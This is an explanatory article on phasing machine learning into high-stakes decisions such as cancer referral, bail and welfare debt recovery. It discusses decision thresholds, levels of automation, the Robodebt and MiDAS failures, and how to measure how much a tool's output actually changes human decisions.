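# Introducing machine learning into high-stakes human decisions by stages

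## Prediction, decision and the two questions to ask

Introducing machine learning into a decision by stages means giving a computer model a small part in that decision at first, and a larger part only once evidence from the earlier use supports it. The practice matters most where a mistake can damage someone's health or take away their liberty or income. Hospitals, courts, lenders and welfare offices already use such models widely. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which more than 60% of Americans lived in places where courts used statistical risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. How large a part a model should have depends on how much harm a wrong decision can do and how much the model's output determines what happens. Both questions rest on the distinction between predicting and deciding.

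### From a score to a decision

A machine-learning model is a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs is derived from past examples rather than written by hand. Given a photograph of a mole, such a model might return a score between 0 and 1, which users often read as the probability that the mole is cancerous. Some products turn the score into a label ("benign") or a recommendation ("refer").

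To turn a prediction into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which to act, and an action to take above it. A judge who has a defendant's risk score must still choose between release without conditions, release with conditions, money bail and detention. A person or body must also answer for the decision, so that there is someone to appeal to. Liu and colleagues describe an imbalance in which officials can act on a model's output or ignore it, while the people whose cases they handle can only respond, appeal or contest.

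Setting the threshold is the first step that takes the harm of mistakes into account. Suppose that treating a person who would never have fallen ill does harm C, and that failing to treat a person who will fall ill does harm L. If the probability of illness is p, the average harm is (1 − p) × C with treatment and p × L without it. Treatment is better when the second figure is larger, which happens when p is above C / (C + L). This threshold is one half when the two harms are equal, and it drops quickly as the missed illness gets worse relative to the needless treatment.

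Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, give the example of an American guideline under which doctors should consider a preventive drug when a woman's predicted risk of invasive breast cancer over five years exceeds 1.66%. By the formula above, that threshold makes sense if leaving a future cancer untreated is about 59 times as bad as treating a woman who did not need it. The model can estimate the risk, but the ratio has to come from somewhere else because no amount of data on tumours can determine it.

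In practice the two parts are harder to separate. Guidelines often apply one conventional threshold to everybody, though the right one may differ from patient to patient. And if the model's assumptions prevent it from matching the true probabilities, a threshold that is right for the true risk can be wrong for the estimated risk. Dominitz and Manski therefore treat the choice of model and the choice of threshold as a single problem. They judge each pairing by its regret in the worst case the planner considers possible. Regret is the chance of making the worse choice multiplied by the loss from making it.

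Good predictions can also change nothing. In a large pilot described by Liu and colleagues, randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers, but they mostly ignored it. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested that the system had little or no effect on students. By contrast, in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising scheme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. A prediction helps only through what people or machines do with it, so Liu and colleagues want evaluators to study prediction, decision and outcome separately.

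### Counting the errors

An invented example shows how a model's mistakes look to a hospital. Of 1,000 patients referred for suspected cancer, 20 have cancer and 980 do not. The model flags every patient whose score is above the threshold. It flags 90% of the patients with cancer (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of those without cancer unflagged (its specificity).

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
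|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 (false alarms) | 116 |
| Not flagged | 2 (missed cases) | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients. A rule that cleared every patient would be right about 980 of them but miss all 20 cancers, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when the disease is rare. Fewer than one in six of the flagged patients have cancer. That share depends on how common the disease is, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. With 60 cancers among the 1,000 referrals, the same model would miss six cancers instead of two and flag the other 54 alongside 94 false alarms, so more than a third of its flags would be correct.

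Lowering the threshold makes the model miss fewer cancers but raise more false alarms. Suppose a lower setting raises sensitivity to 95% and cuts specificity to 75%. The model now misses one cancer, and false alarms rise from 98 to 245. Whether finding one more cancer justifies 147 more frightened patients and the extra appointments is again a question about harm. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of systems that read chest X-rays, counts this adjustability as a difference from radiologists. Some models do badly on both kinds of error. Liu and colleagues cite an outside check of a widely used hospital model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients in hospital.

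In a close British counterpart to the referral example, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has assessed a skin cancer model named DERM. NICE advises the health service in England on treatments and devices, and its *Committee discussion* reports that only 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer are cancer. Studies of DERM working alone put its sensitivity between 94% and 100% and its specificity between 45% and 73%. With 95% sensitivity and 73% specificity, DERM would catch 57 of the 60 cancers in 1,000 urgent referrals, miss three and raise about 254 false alarms. NICE's outside assessors estimated that a human check of the model's output could raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%, which would reduce the missed cancers from three to about one.

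Such figures depend on which patients they were measured in. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first three months of DERM at a hospital in north-west England and found a specificity of only 21%. They calculated it from lesions that doctors had biopsied, so the plainly harmless ones, which a model clears most easily, were largely absent. Anyone who compared that 21% with the 73% as if both described all referrals would badly misjudge the product.

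### One score, three uses

Now keep the 1,000 patients, the model and every score exactly the same, and change only what the hospital does with the output.

The hospital could use the scores to order the queue. Doctors would still see all 1,000 patients, highest scores first, but the two people whose cancers the model scored low would be seen late and could be harmed by the delay. Or the hospital could show the model's label to the doctor who examines each patient. That doctor may well spot the two cancers, unless a reassuring label makes the examination less careful. Or the hospital could close the 884 unflagged referrals by letter. The two people with cancer would then stay at home believing they are well. Closing these referrals would cut the number of patients doctors see from 1,000 to 116, but only by skipping the examinations that might have found the two cancers.

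DERM's makers offer it for more than one such role. According to NICE's *The technologies*, a hospital may run it automatically or have a health professional give each case a second read, and a "benign" label discharges the patient from the urgent pathway. At the hospital that Earnshaw and colleagues studied, a human checked every discharge the model proposed. Among 311 cases that had a model diagnosis and a human review, the reviewers sent 80 patients on to a clinic. Four of those patients had cancers that the model had labelled benign: three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and one squamous cell carcinoma, which can. Without the human review, all four would have left the urgent pathway. The model may have missed other cancers, because the 231 patients whom the reviewers discharged did not have biopsies.

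The same study includes an even clearer example of how one output can have different consequences. The model labelled three patients' lesions as actinic keratosis, a patch of sun damage that sometimes turns cancerous. All three patients had cancer, and one had an invasive melanoma. Doctors saw them because this hospital gave patients with that label a clinic appointment. Earnshaw and colleagues warn that a hospital that gave such lesions low priority might see the same patients only after a long delay.

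Breast screening offers a similar choice of roles. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* sorts the published arrangements into three kinds. The model can act as a second, independent reader of the X-ray, determine how many humans, if any, will read the image, or only mark the image for a human who makes the whole decision. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* tested a single system in three such roles. Its researchers set the thresholds partly to cut the reading workload by about half in each arrangement, which shows that a threshold can reflect staffing needs as well as medical ones.

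A missed melanoma is equally dangerous in all of these arrangements, but they differ in how directly the model's error affects the patient. Any proposed use therefore raises two separate questions. The first is how much harm a wrong decision can do (the stakes), which depends on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it and how many people it reaches. The second is how far the model's output determines the decision (the machine influence), which can range from not at all to completely.

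People tend to treat these two questions as one. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook chapter *Deploying AI* observes that a diagnostic program might be low-stakes when it reminds doctors of possibilities they had forgotten, and high-stakes when they rely on it. The observation is sound, but it uses "stakes" to cover both the seriousness of the illness, which is the same in both cases, and the doctors' reliance on the program, which differs. Separating the questions is useful because a hospital can do little about how dangerous melanoma is but can change the model's role by changing a procedure. It also explains why complete automation is sometimes harmless, as with film recommendations, and why a poor model can do no damage in a cancer clinic if the doctors never see its scores. The stakes are usually easier to establish than the model's role, because a procedure that calls a model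 "advisory" may not describe how doctors use it, and finding out takes measurement.

### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers were grading the influence of machines long before machine learning reached hospitals. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how to divide work between a human operator and a partly autonomous underwater vehicle. Their MIT report introduced a ten-level scale that later writers still use. Its usual form is as follows.

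| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human decides and does everything |
| 2 | Lists the full range of options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves |
| 6 | Allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the human afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the human only on request |
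| 9 | Acts, and tells the human only when its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts on everything, without regard to the human |

Some steps are larger than others. If the human is distracted, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes ahead at level 6. At level 7 the human can no longer prevent an action and can only respond to it. In the referral example, showing a label to the examining doctor is level 4. Closing referrals after a human has approved each closure is level 5, and closing them without a human seeing them first is level 7 or higher, depending on what the doctors are told afterwards.

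Ordering the queue fits the scale badly. The computer sorts the patients with nobody checking, which looks like a high level, yet a doctor makes every diagnosis unaided, which looks like level 1. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) handles this kind of difficulty by dividing automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. For a skin referral, the four would be taking the photograph, scoring it, choosing between discharge and an appointment, and sending the letter. In NICE's account of DERM, staff take the photograph and the model scores it. The dispute is about the third function, the choice between discharge and an appointment.

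Parasuraman and colleagues also proposed criteria for choosing a level of automation. They put the effects on human performance first, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They then considered how reliable the automation is and how much harm its decisions and actions could cause. This last criterion makes the stakes an explicit reason to give a machine more or less influence, but it does not specify how much the stakes should limit that influence.

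Newer scales apply the approach to other fields. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) connects the 1978 levels to the standard levels of driving automation and then to AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by the user's role, starting with an operator who directs every action. It treats autonomy as a design decision that need not depend on the agent's capability, so designers can give a very capable system a small role or a mediocre one a large role.

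By late 2026, organisations are running AI agents at scale that use software tools, change files and make payments. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe these agents as producing actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review. Models that only score one case at a time are advancing too. Earnshaw and colleagues report that a growing number of hospitals are considering letting DERM work without human review, so the people who run clinics now face the question of how much to leave to the machine.

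## What makes a decision high-stakes

The stakes of a decision depend on how severe the harm of a mistake is and how many people it reaches. Reversibility can matter just as much. A bank can refund a fee it charged by mistake, but nobody can give back a year spent in prison. The stakes also depend on how much time there is to notice and correct a mistake before it does damage, and on whether the person affected has any practical way to contest it, though these two factors are easier to overlook.

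Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, identified some of the same parts by analysing 774 cases of AI in use, 261 of which involved harm. They rate how serious an error's consequences are, how easily someone can detect it and how much effort it takes to correct. A Spotify listener who dislikes a song notices at once and skips it. Step counters make frequent errors, but users tolerate them because they mostly want to see a pattern. Errors that are hard to detect can have worse consequences even when they are rare.

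Child protection in the United States has several of these features. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate a report of abuse, an investigator decides whether the allegations hold up, and a court may then remove the child from home. *A Conceptual Framework for Using Machine Learning to Support Child Welfare Decisions* (Chor, Rodolfa and Ghani, 2022) points out that agencies make the most important of these decisions at the start, when they know least about the child. By the time a child is in foster care, the records are much fuller, but nobody can undo the earlier decisions. Mistakes in either direction can also do serious harm, since an agency can leave a child in danger or break up a family that would have coped.

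Stakes are easy to confuse with difficulty, which is how much skill or information a decision takes, and with uncertainty, which is how unsure the right answer remains after everyone has done their work. Guessing which film a stranger will enjoy is difficult and uncertain, but little depends on it. Checking that donated blood matches a patient's blood group is a routine test with a clear answer, but a mistake can be fatal. In an example from Saxena and colleagues, a few speech recognition errors do no harm in a voicemail transcript but can matter a great deal in a court record. The distinction matters in practice because managers most want to automate easy tasks, and a mistake in an easy task can still do serious harm.

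### From one case to a whole programme

A decision that is minor for each person can still do great harm across a programme. The expected harm is the number of cases, times the error rate, times the average harm per error. If a surgical unit makes 200 decisions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, and each error kills a patient, the expected harm is two deaths a year. If a benefits agency sends 400,000 letters and 10% of them wrongly demand $500, the expected harm is $20 million, spread over 40,000 people.

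The formula cannot rank these two programmes unless somebody measures deaths and dollars on a single scale. Many people would refuse to do that, or would deny that any number of small losses can outweigh a death. It is safer to report the harm to one person and the total harm separately, and to treat a programme as high-stakes if either is large.

Planners need to average harm over the errors that occur, and they can easily get this average wrong before they have seen those errors. Suppose half the people in a programme have steady wages, an error rate of 2% and savings that limit the harm of an error to 1 unit. The other half have irregular wages, an error rate of 18% and no savings, so an error does them 5 units of harm. Multiplying the overall error rate of 10% by the midpoint of the two harms, 3 units, gives an expected harm of 0.3 units per person. The true figure is 0.46, because most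 of the errors fall on the people they hurt most.

### When errors happen together

Two programmes with the same expected harm can have very different worst years. Let N be the number of decisions and p the probability that any one of them is wrong. Let r be the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when all the decisions go wrong together or not at all. The average number of errors is Np whatever the value of r. The variance is the sum of N separate variances, each equal to p(1 − p), plus a covariance of rp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of decisions. That gives:

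Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

With 10,000 cases and a 1% error rate, the average is 100 errors whether or not the errors are correlated. The standard deviation is about 10 if the errors are independent and about 315 if the correlation between them, r, is 0.1. With independent errors, nearly every batch of 10,000 would contain between 70 and 130. With a correlation of 0.1, one possible pattern is that ten batches in eleven contain no errors and the eleventh contains 1,100. A manager who tried such a system on a single batch would probably see no errors.

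Correlation between errors can change the expected total harm, because harms often do not simply add up. An appeals office that can clear 150 cases a month can easily handle 100 errors, but 1,100 would keep some people waiting for more than seven months.

Human errors are correlated too, when staff share the same training or follow the same bad instruction. But staff differ from one another, and some notice when an instruction makes no sense, whereas a program applies its rule to every case. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) argues that people can decide a standard process is wrong and depart from it, which stops them from applying a bad rule too rigidly.

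Errors can also affect the same person repeatedly. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which every employer screens applicants with the same software. Someone wrongly rejected by one employer can normally try another, but here they would find no job anywhere. The rejection might also be close to arbitrary, because equally accurate models often disagree about individuals. Meyer and colleagues cite an estimate that, for a well-known reoffending dataset, switching between about equally good models of one simple type could change the prediction in 44% of cases.

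Correlated errors have one advantage in that a single correction can fix them all, but somebody has to notice the fault and be willing to act.

### Uses that look harmless

The stakes depend on the decision that follows the machine's output, though people often judge them by the output itself. When a program reminds doctors of diagnoses they may have forgotten, a useless suggestion wastes only a few seconds, but a doctor may come to treat a short list as a sign that there is nothing else to rule out. If the doctor then wrongly stops looking, the harm is as serious as the disease that was missed. The mistake is hard to notice in time because nothing on the screen shows what the program left out.

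The order of a queue can cause harm that is just as hard to notice. If a clinic sees 50 of its 1,000 referrals each working day, the last patient waits four weeks. That delay may hardly matter for a slow-growing skin lesion, but it might matter for an aggressive cancer, and the clinic cannot undo it.

Caetano and colleagues describe an American system, NarxCare, that flags patients who may be concealing an opioid addiction. The flag only alerts the doctor, but a patient in severe pain may go home without medication because of it. They cite a press report of a study in which a fifth of the wrong flags were on cancer patients, who naturally see several specialists for their illness. Neither doctors nor patients could find out whether the system allowed for this, so patients had little basis for contesting a flag. The field in which a system operates is therefore only a rough guide to the stakes,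 though many laws rely on it.

A letter asking someone to repay part of an old benefit also looks minor, because the sender can withdraw it and the recipient can reply. Australia tested that assumption when it sent such letters to hundreds of thousands of people.

### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, known as Robodebt. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and their entitlement depended on that fortnight's earnings. To check the reports, the department took income figures from the tax office and spread them evenly over time, dividing a year's income by 26, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. Their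 truthful reports of zero income while on benefits would look false.

Officials already compared tax and welfare data before Robodebt. Caetano and colleagues explain that staff reviewed a subset of the mismatches and gathered more evidence before deciding that anyone owed money. The legal magazine LSJ quotes an official finding that staff had used averaging "relatively seldom", and usually with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, a mismatch triggered a letter. If the recipient failed to explain the mismatch, the department recorded a debt and took the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. The arithmetic was no harder than before, but recipients now had to disprove the result, sometimes for income they had earned years earlier.

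According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or roughly A$2,000 each. Some of these people did owe money, since the court's categories include people whose debts, properly recalculated, were at least as large as what the department had taken. But A$2,000 is a lot of money to someone on benefits, and people took out loans or drained their retirement savings to pay. The judge wrote that there were many documented deaths connected to the debts.

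Before the scheme began, government lawyers and policy staff had warned that averaging might not fit the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. Tribunals later rejected averaging in many cases, but the department kept using it, so a recipient could appeal and win while the same rule kept producing debts for everyone else.

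The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions, access for independent experts to agencies' rules and algorithms, and a body with the power to audit such systems. The inquiry referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to Kyabram Free Press' *Two found corrupt over robodebt but Morrison cleared*, the anti-corruption commission did not refer either to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence.

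A first settlement, in 2021, paid about A$112 million. The inquiry then uncovered documents the claimants had not seen, which supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People from whom the department wrongly took money can accept A$1,750 without providing evidence. Those who ask for an individual assessment may receive more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. About 125,000 claimants have registered, according to SBS. In October 2026 Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gave mid-2028 as the expected start of the individually assessed payments, about thirteen years after the scheme began.

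The government expected the budget package that contained Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) estimated that the scheme instead cost A$565 million before the second settlement.

### MiDAS

Michigan had made a similar mistake two years earlier. After the 2008 financial crisis and the recession that followed, its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In October 2013 the agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide fraud cases automatically. It also ran MiDAS on six years of old claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports about 50,000 fraud findings by August 2015. By early 2017 the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of them were false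 and acknowledged a 93% error rate among findings no human had reviewed.

In Michigan, 93% of the accusations were wrong, so about one in fourteen was right. In the invented cancer clinic of the previous section, nearly one flag in six was right. A false alarm meant an unnecessary appointment at the clinic but a large fine in Michigan. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later acknowledged imposing these penalties without having a human check the computer's conclusions. One of the four accused workers who spoke to Bridge Magazine had declared bankruptcy.

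A right of appeal protects people only if they learn of the decision in time to use it. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a state auditor's finding that in 2014 the agency had not given the accused proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. The auditor also found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud accusation upheld, so with proper notice, appeals should have caught many of the errors.

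In 2017 the state agreed to better safeguards, including notice of an accusation and time to respond (Michigan Public, *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, 2017). It resisted paying compensation until Michigan's Supreme Court ruled against it in 2022, and then settled for $20 million (Michigan Public, 2022). The settlement covered only people whose property the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, about 40,000 people were accused and about 8,100 were listed as eligible claimants. Divided equally among those eligible, $20 million would come to less than $2,500 each before legal fees.

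### What carries over to learned models

Both systems ran largely on fixed rules and data matching, so neither is a good example of machine learning. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of Robodebt as "a system of business rules". The government had considered using AI, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, but ruled it out after its advisers raised doubts about the quality of the data. The two cases therefore don't show how often learned models make mistakes. A learned model might even have done better, for example by recognising the irregular earners for whom averaging gave wrong results.

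The government harmed recipients by applying one faulty rule to a very large number of people, acting on the result without a check, and leaving those people to prove the mistake. An agency could do the same with a learned model, and it might take longer to find the fault. Anyone who read the averaging rule could see what was wrong with it, as the government's own lawyers did. Caetano and colleagues warn that managers and auditors may be unable to read the rules that a model derives from data. If so, they would have to find a similar fault by measuring the model's errors or listening to complaints.

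### How public attitudes vary with the stakes

People are warier of machine decisions when more is at stake, although the evidence is thin. *In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) asked 320 online workers to rate two imagined uses of AI, setting a prison sentence and planning meals. On a four-point scale, trust averaged 2.0 for sentencing and 2.4 for meals. Ratings of technical competence, which included whether AI was appropriate for the task, averaged 2.2 and 2.7. Participants thought the two systems equally likely to give consistent results, so they were not simply assuming that the sentencing system would be more erratic.

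The difference in trust is modest for two such different tasks. A promise to make information about the model's training data and accuracy available raised trust by the same 0.4 points. The tasks also differ in more than their stakes. A prison sentence is a punishment and a moral judgement, and several participants objected that a machine has no empathy, an objection nobody raised about meals. The survey is several years old, and attitudes may have changed.

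Meyer and colleagues separated stakes from uncertainty more carefully. They had 199 people rate a range of tasks on both, then chose eight tasks for their main survey. Participants in that survey learned that two equally good models could disagree about the same person, and said how they would resolve the disagreement. The most popular answer was to let a human expert decide, and the least popular was to choose at random, which some philosophers consider the fairest method. These preferences varied significantly with the stakes of the task.

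Ashoori and Weisz found little difference in trust between decisions made by an expert with an AI's help and decisions made by the AI alone, which is surprising given that preference for experts. Some participants read that a judge or a chef would make the final decision with the AI's help, and others read that the AI would decide alone. Trust averaged 2.3 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. One participant distrusted the sentencing process even with a judge in charge, because the judge would still consider input from a system that might be flawed.

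## How much the machine's output decides

A judge who receives a risk score may ignore it, weigh it against other evidence or follow it automatically. A court rule that calls the score "advisory" permits all three. We can tell them apart by asking what would have happened to the same defendant if the score had been different.

### A counterfactual measure

Suppose a tool recommends either detention or release. Its influence is the difference that the recommendation makes to the chance of detention, with everything else about the case held fixed:

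Influence = P(detained if the tool recommends detention) − P(detained if the tool recommends release)

If judges detain 60% of comparable defendants when the tool recommends detention and 35% when it recommends release, the influence is 0.25. Under full automation the two figures are 100% and 0%, so the influence is 1. If the judges never look at the tool, the figures are equal and the influence is 0.

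An average of 0.25 can arise in very different ways. The tool might sway the judges slightly in every case. Or the judges might detain 35 of every 100 defendants and release 40 regardless of what the tool recommends, and follow it for the other 25. The process is then fully automatic for those 25 people, whose cases were probably the hardest to decide.

Measuring a tool's effect on judges requires comparable defendants. Those whom a tool recommends detaining tend to have longer criminal records than the rest, and judges would detain more of them even without the tool. Comparing the two groups' detention rates would therefore overstate the tool's effect.

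### Trials and cut-offs

The cleanest solution is to compute the recommendation in every case but show it to the decision-maker in only a random selection of them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release without payment. The shares below are calculated from the trial's case counts.

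| Cases in which the judge imposed cash bail | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Tool recommended release | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The gap was about 28 points even when the judge had not seen the recommendation, because the judge and the tool were responding to many of the same facts. Showing the recommendation added about 12 points, so 0.12 is a much better estimate of its influence than the 0.40 suggested by the right-hand column alone. The estimate of 0.12 is right only if both kinds of case are about equally easy to sway, because the trial compared showing each recommendation with showing none and never replaced a recommendation with its opposite.

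A larger trial of the same tool found even less influence. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,855 people arrested in four Utah counties, where judges made the first bail decision from written files without a hearing. When the tool recommended release without bail, judges granted it in about 20% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 28% after seeing it, so judges who saw the recommendation still went against it about seven times in ten. When the tool did not recommend release, the figures were 15% and 16%. That puts the influence at roughly 0.07, nearly all of it toward leniency.

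Where nobody has run a trial, researchers can sometimes measure a tool's influence by comparing people just either side of a cut-off score. Two such defendants are nearly identical but get different recommendations from the tool. Virginia's courts began using risk scores in sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The tool's influence on the decision to lock someone up was therefore about 0.06 for defendants near the cut-off. The method cannot measure its influence for those with much higher or lower scores.

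Fewer than half of the people the Virginia tool recommended for diversion received it. Age explains part of the judges' resistance. The tool gave young defendants high risk scores because they reoffend more often, while judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. The actual rise was 4 points. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

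### Why override rates mislead

Most organisations have no trial and no convenient cut-off, but they may have a log of how often staff overrode the machine. It is not safe to infer from a low override rate that the machine's output determines decisions, or from a high one that staff are exercising healthy independence.

Suppose the doctors at two clinics depart from a model's label in 2% of cases. Working alone, the doctors at the first clinic would have disagreed with the model in 2% of cases, and they always keep to their own view. The doctors at the second would have disagreed in 30% of cases, but they give way in 28 of every 30 disagreements. The two clinics' logs look the same, but the model has changed none of the decisions at the first clinic and 28% of them at the second.

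*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by defining reliance as the chance that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. By this definition, reliance is 0 at the first clinic and about 93% at the second. It is undefined when the person and the AI always agree.

To use this definition, researchers need to know what people would have decided alone. They can ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, or compare people who saw the advice with people who did not, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does for some of its data. The paper divides the difference between the two groups' average decisions by the share of the unadvised group who disagreed with the AI, because only people who would have disagreed on their own could switch to the AI's answer.

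In Dane County, the judge agreed with the tool's recommendation in about 76% of cases when it was displayed and 70% when it was hidden, so the display accounts for only about 6 points of the agreement.

A high override rate does not mean that people are catching mistakes either. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time and participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They rejected 28% of the good advice and 39% of the bad. Because good advice was three times as common, most of their overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and they still accepted most of the bad advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) make a related criticism of research in this area, that agreement rates do not show whether the advice changed anyone's mind or whether the change was for the better.

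### Nominal and actual influence

A machine's nominal influence is the role the rules give it, and its actual influence is how much decisions change with its output. In Virginia and Utah, the tools were nominally advisory, and judges did treat them as advice. Elsewhere, an advisory tool can come close to deciding everything, for several reasons.

Workload is the plainest influence on how much the machine's output decides. In March 2023 ProPublica reported on a system at the American health insurer Cigna that matched tests and procedures against approved diagnoses and sent the mismatches to company doctors for denial. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. Doctors formally made each decision, but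 nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the matching program must have determined nearly all of them.

Disagreeing with the output also takes effort, because a person who doubts it has to go back to the evidence, work out whether they or the output is wrong, and perhaps justify the answer to a superior. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, call this a reconciliation cost. It can lead people to accept the output, but they point out that experts who face too many contradictions may instead start ignoring the advice altogether. Defaults make one choice easier than the other, for instance when accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation.

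The order of work also matters. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke observe in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that in most such systems people start from the machine's recommendation and reason backwards from it. The recommendation can then act as an anchor, meaning that people adjust too little from it. Asking for the person's own judgement first may help, although they must still make sense of an analysis they took no part in.

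Finally, following a recommendation can protect a decision-maker from blame. Kentucky's bail judges already had risk predictions when a new policy in June 2011 added a recommendation not to set money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. The recommendation by itself increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people on minor charges with no risk factors, whom judges would almost certainly have considered low-risk without the prediction.

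Albright suggests that judges had less to fear from a release that went wrong if they could point to the recommendation. The data fit that explanation but do not show the judges' motives. In Virginia, a separate tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences fell on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac similarly guess that a low score may have given judges political cover for leniency they already thought right.

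### Influence before anyone decides

A person who decides freely in every case they see may still have little control over the results if a machine chooses those cases. In the invented cancer clinic, suppose that doctors examine the 116 flagged patients without looking at their scores. The model has no influence on the diagnosis of those patients, but it alone determines that the other 884 are not examined. An evaluator therefore has to measure the model's influence over everyone who entered the process, including the people no human considered.

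The machine can also select the facts. Holmberg and colleagues argue that designers often automate a decision without intending to, because their tools take over the analysis that leads up to it. A caseworker may decide independently after reading a machine-written summary, but never learn that it left out an old injury. The counterfactual question of whether a different summary would have changed the decision still applies. It is harder to answer because a summary can vary in far more ways than a bail recommendation, which has only two possible values.

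### Reviewers who can change the outcome

Organisations often describe a system as having a "human in the loop", but the phrase can describe very different arrangements. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) classify these arrangements by how the human's answer can affect the result, using a route planner as an example. If the planner offers the driver one route to accept or reject, they call the arrangement trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes and the driver picks one, they call it an endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver's answers steer each stage of the planner's calculation.

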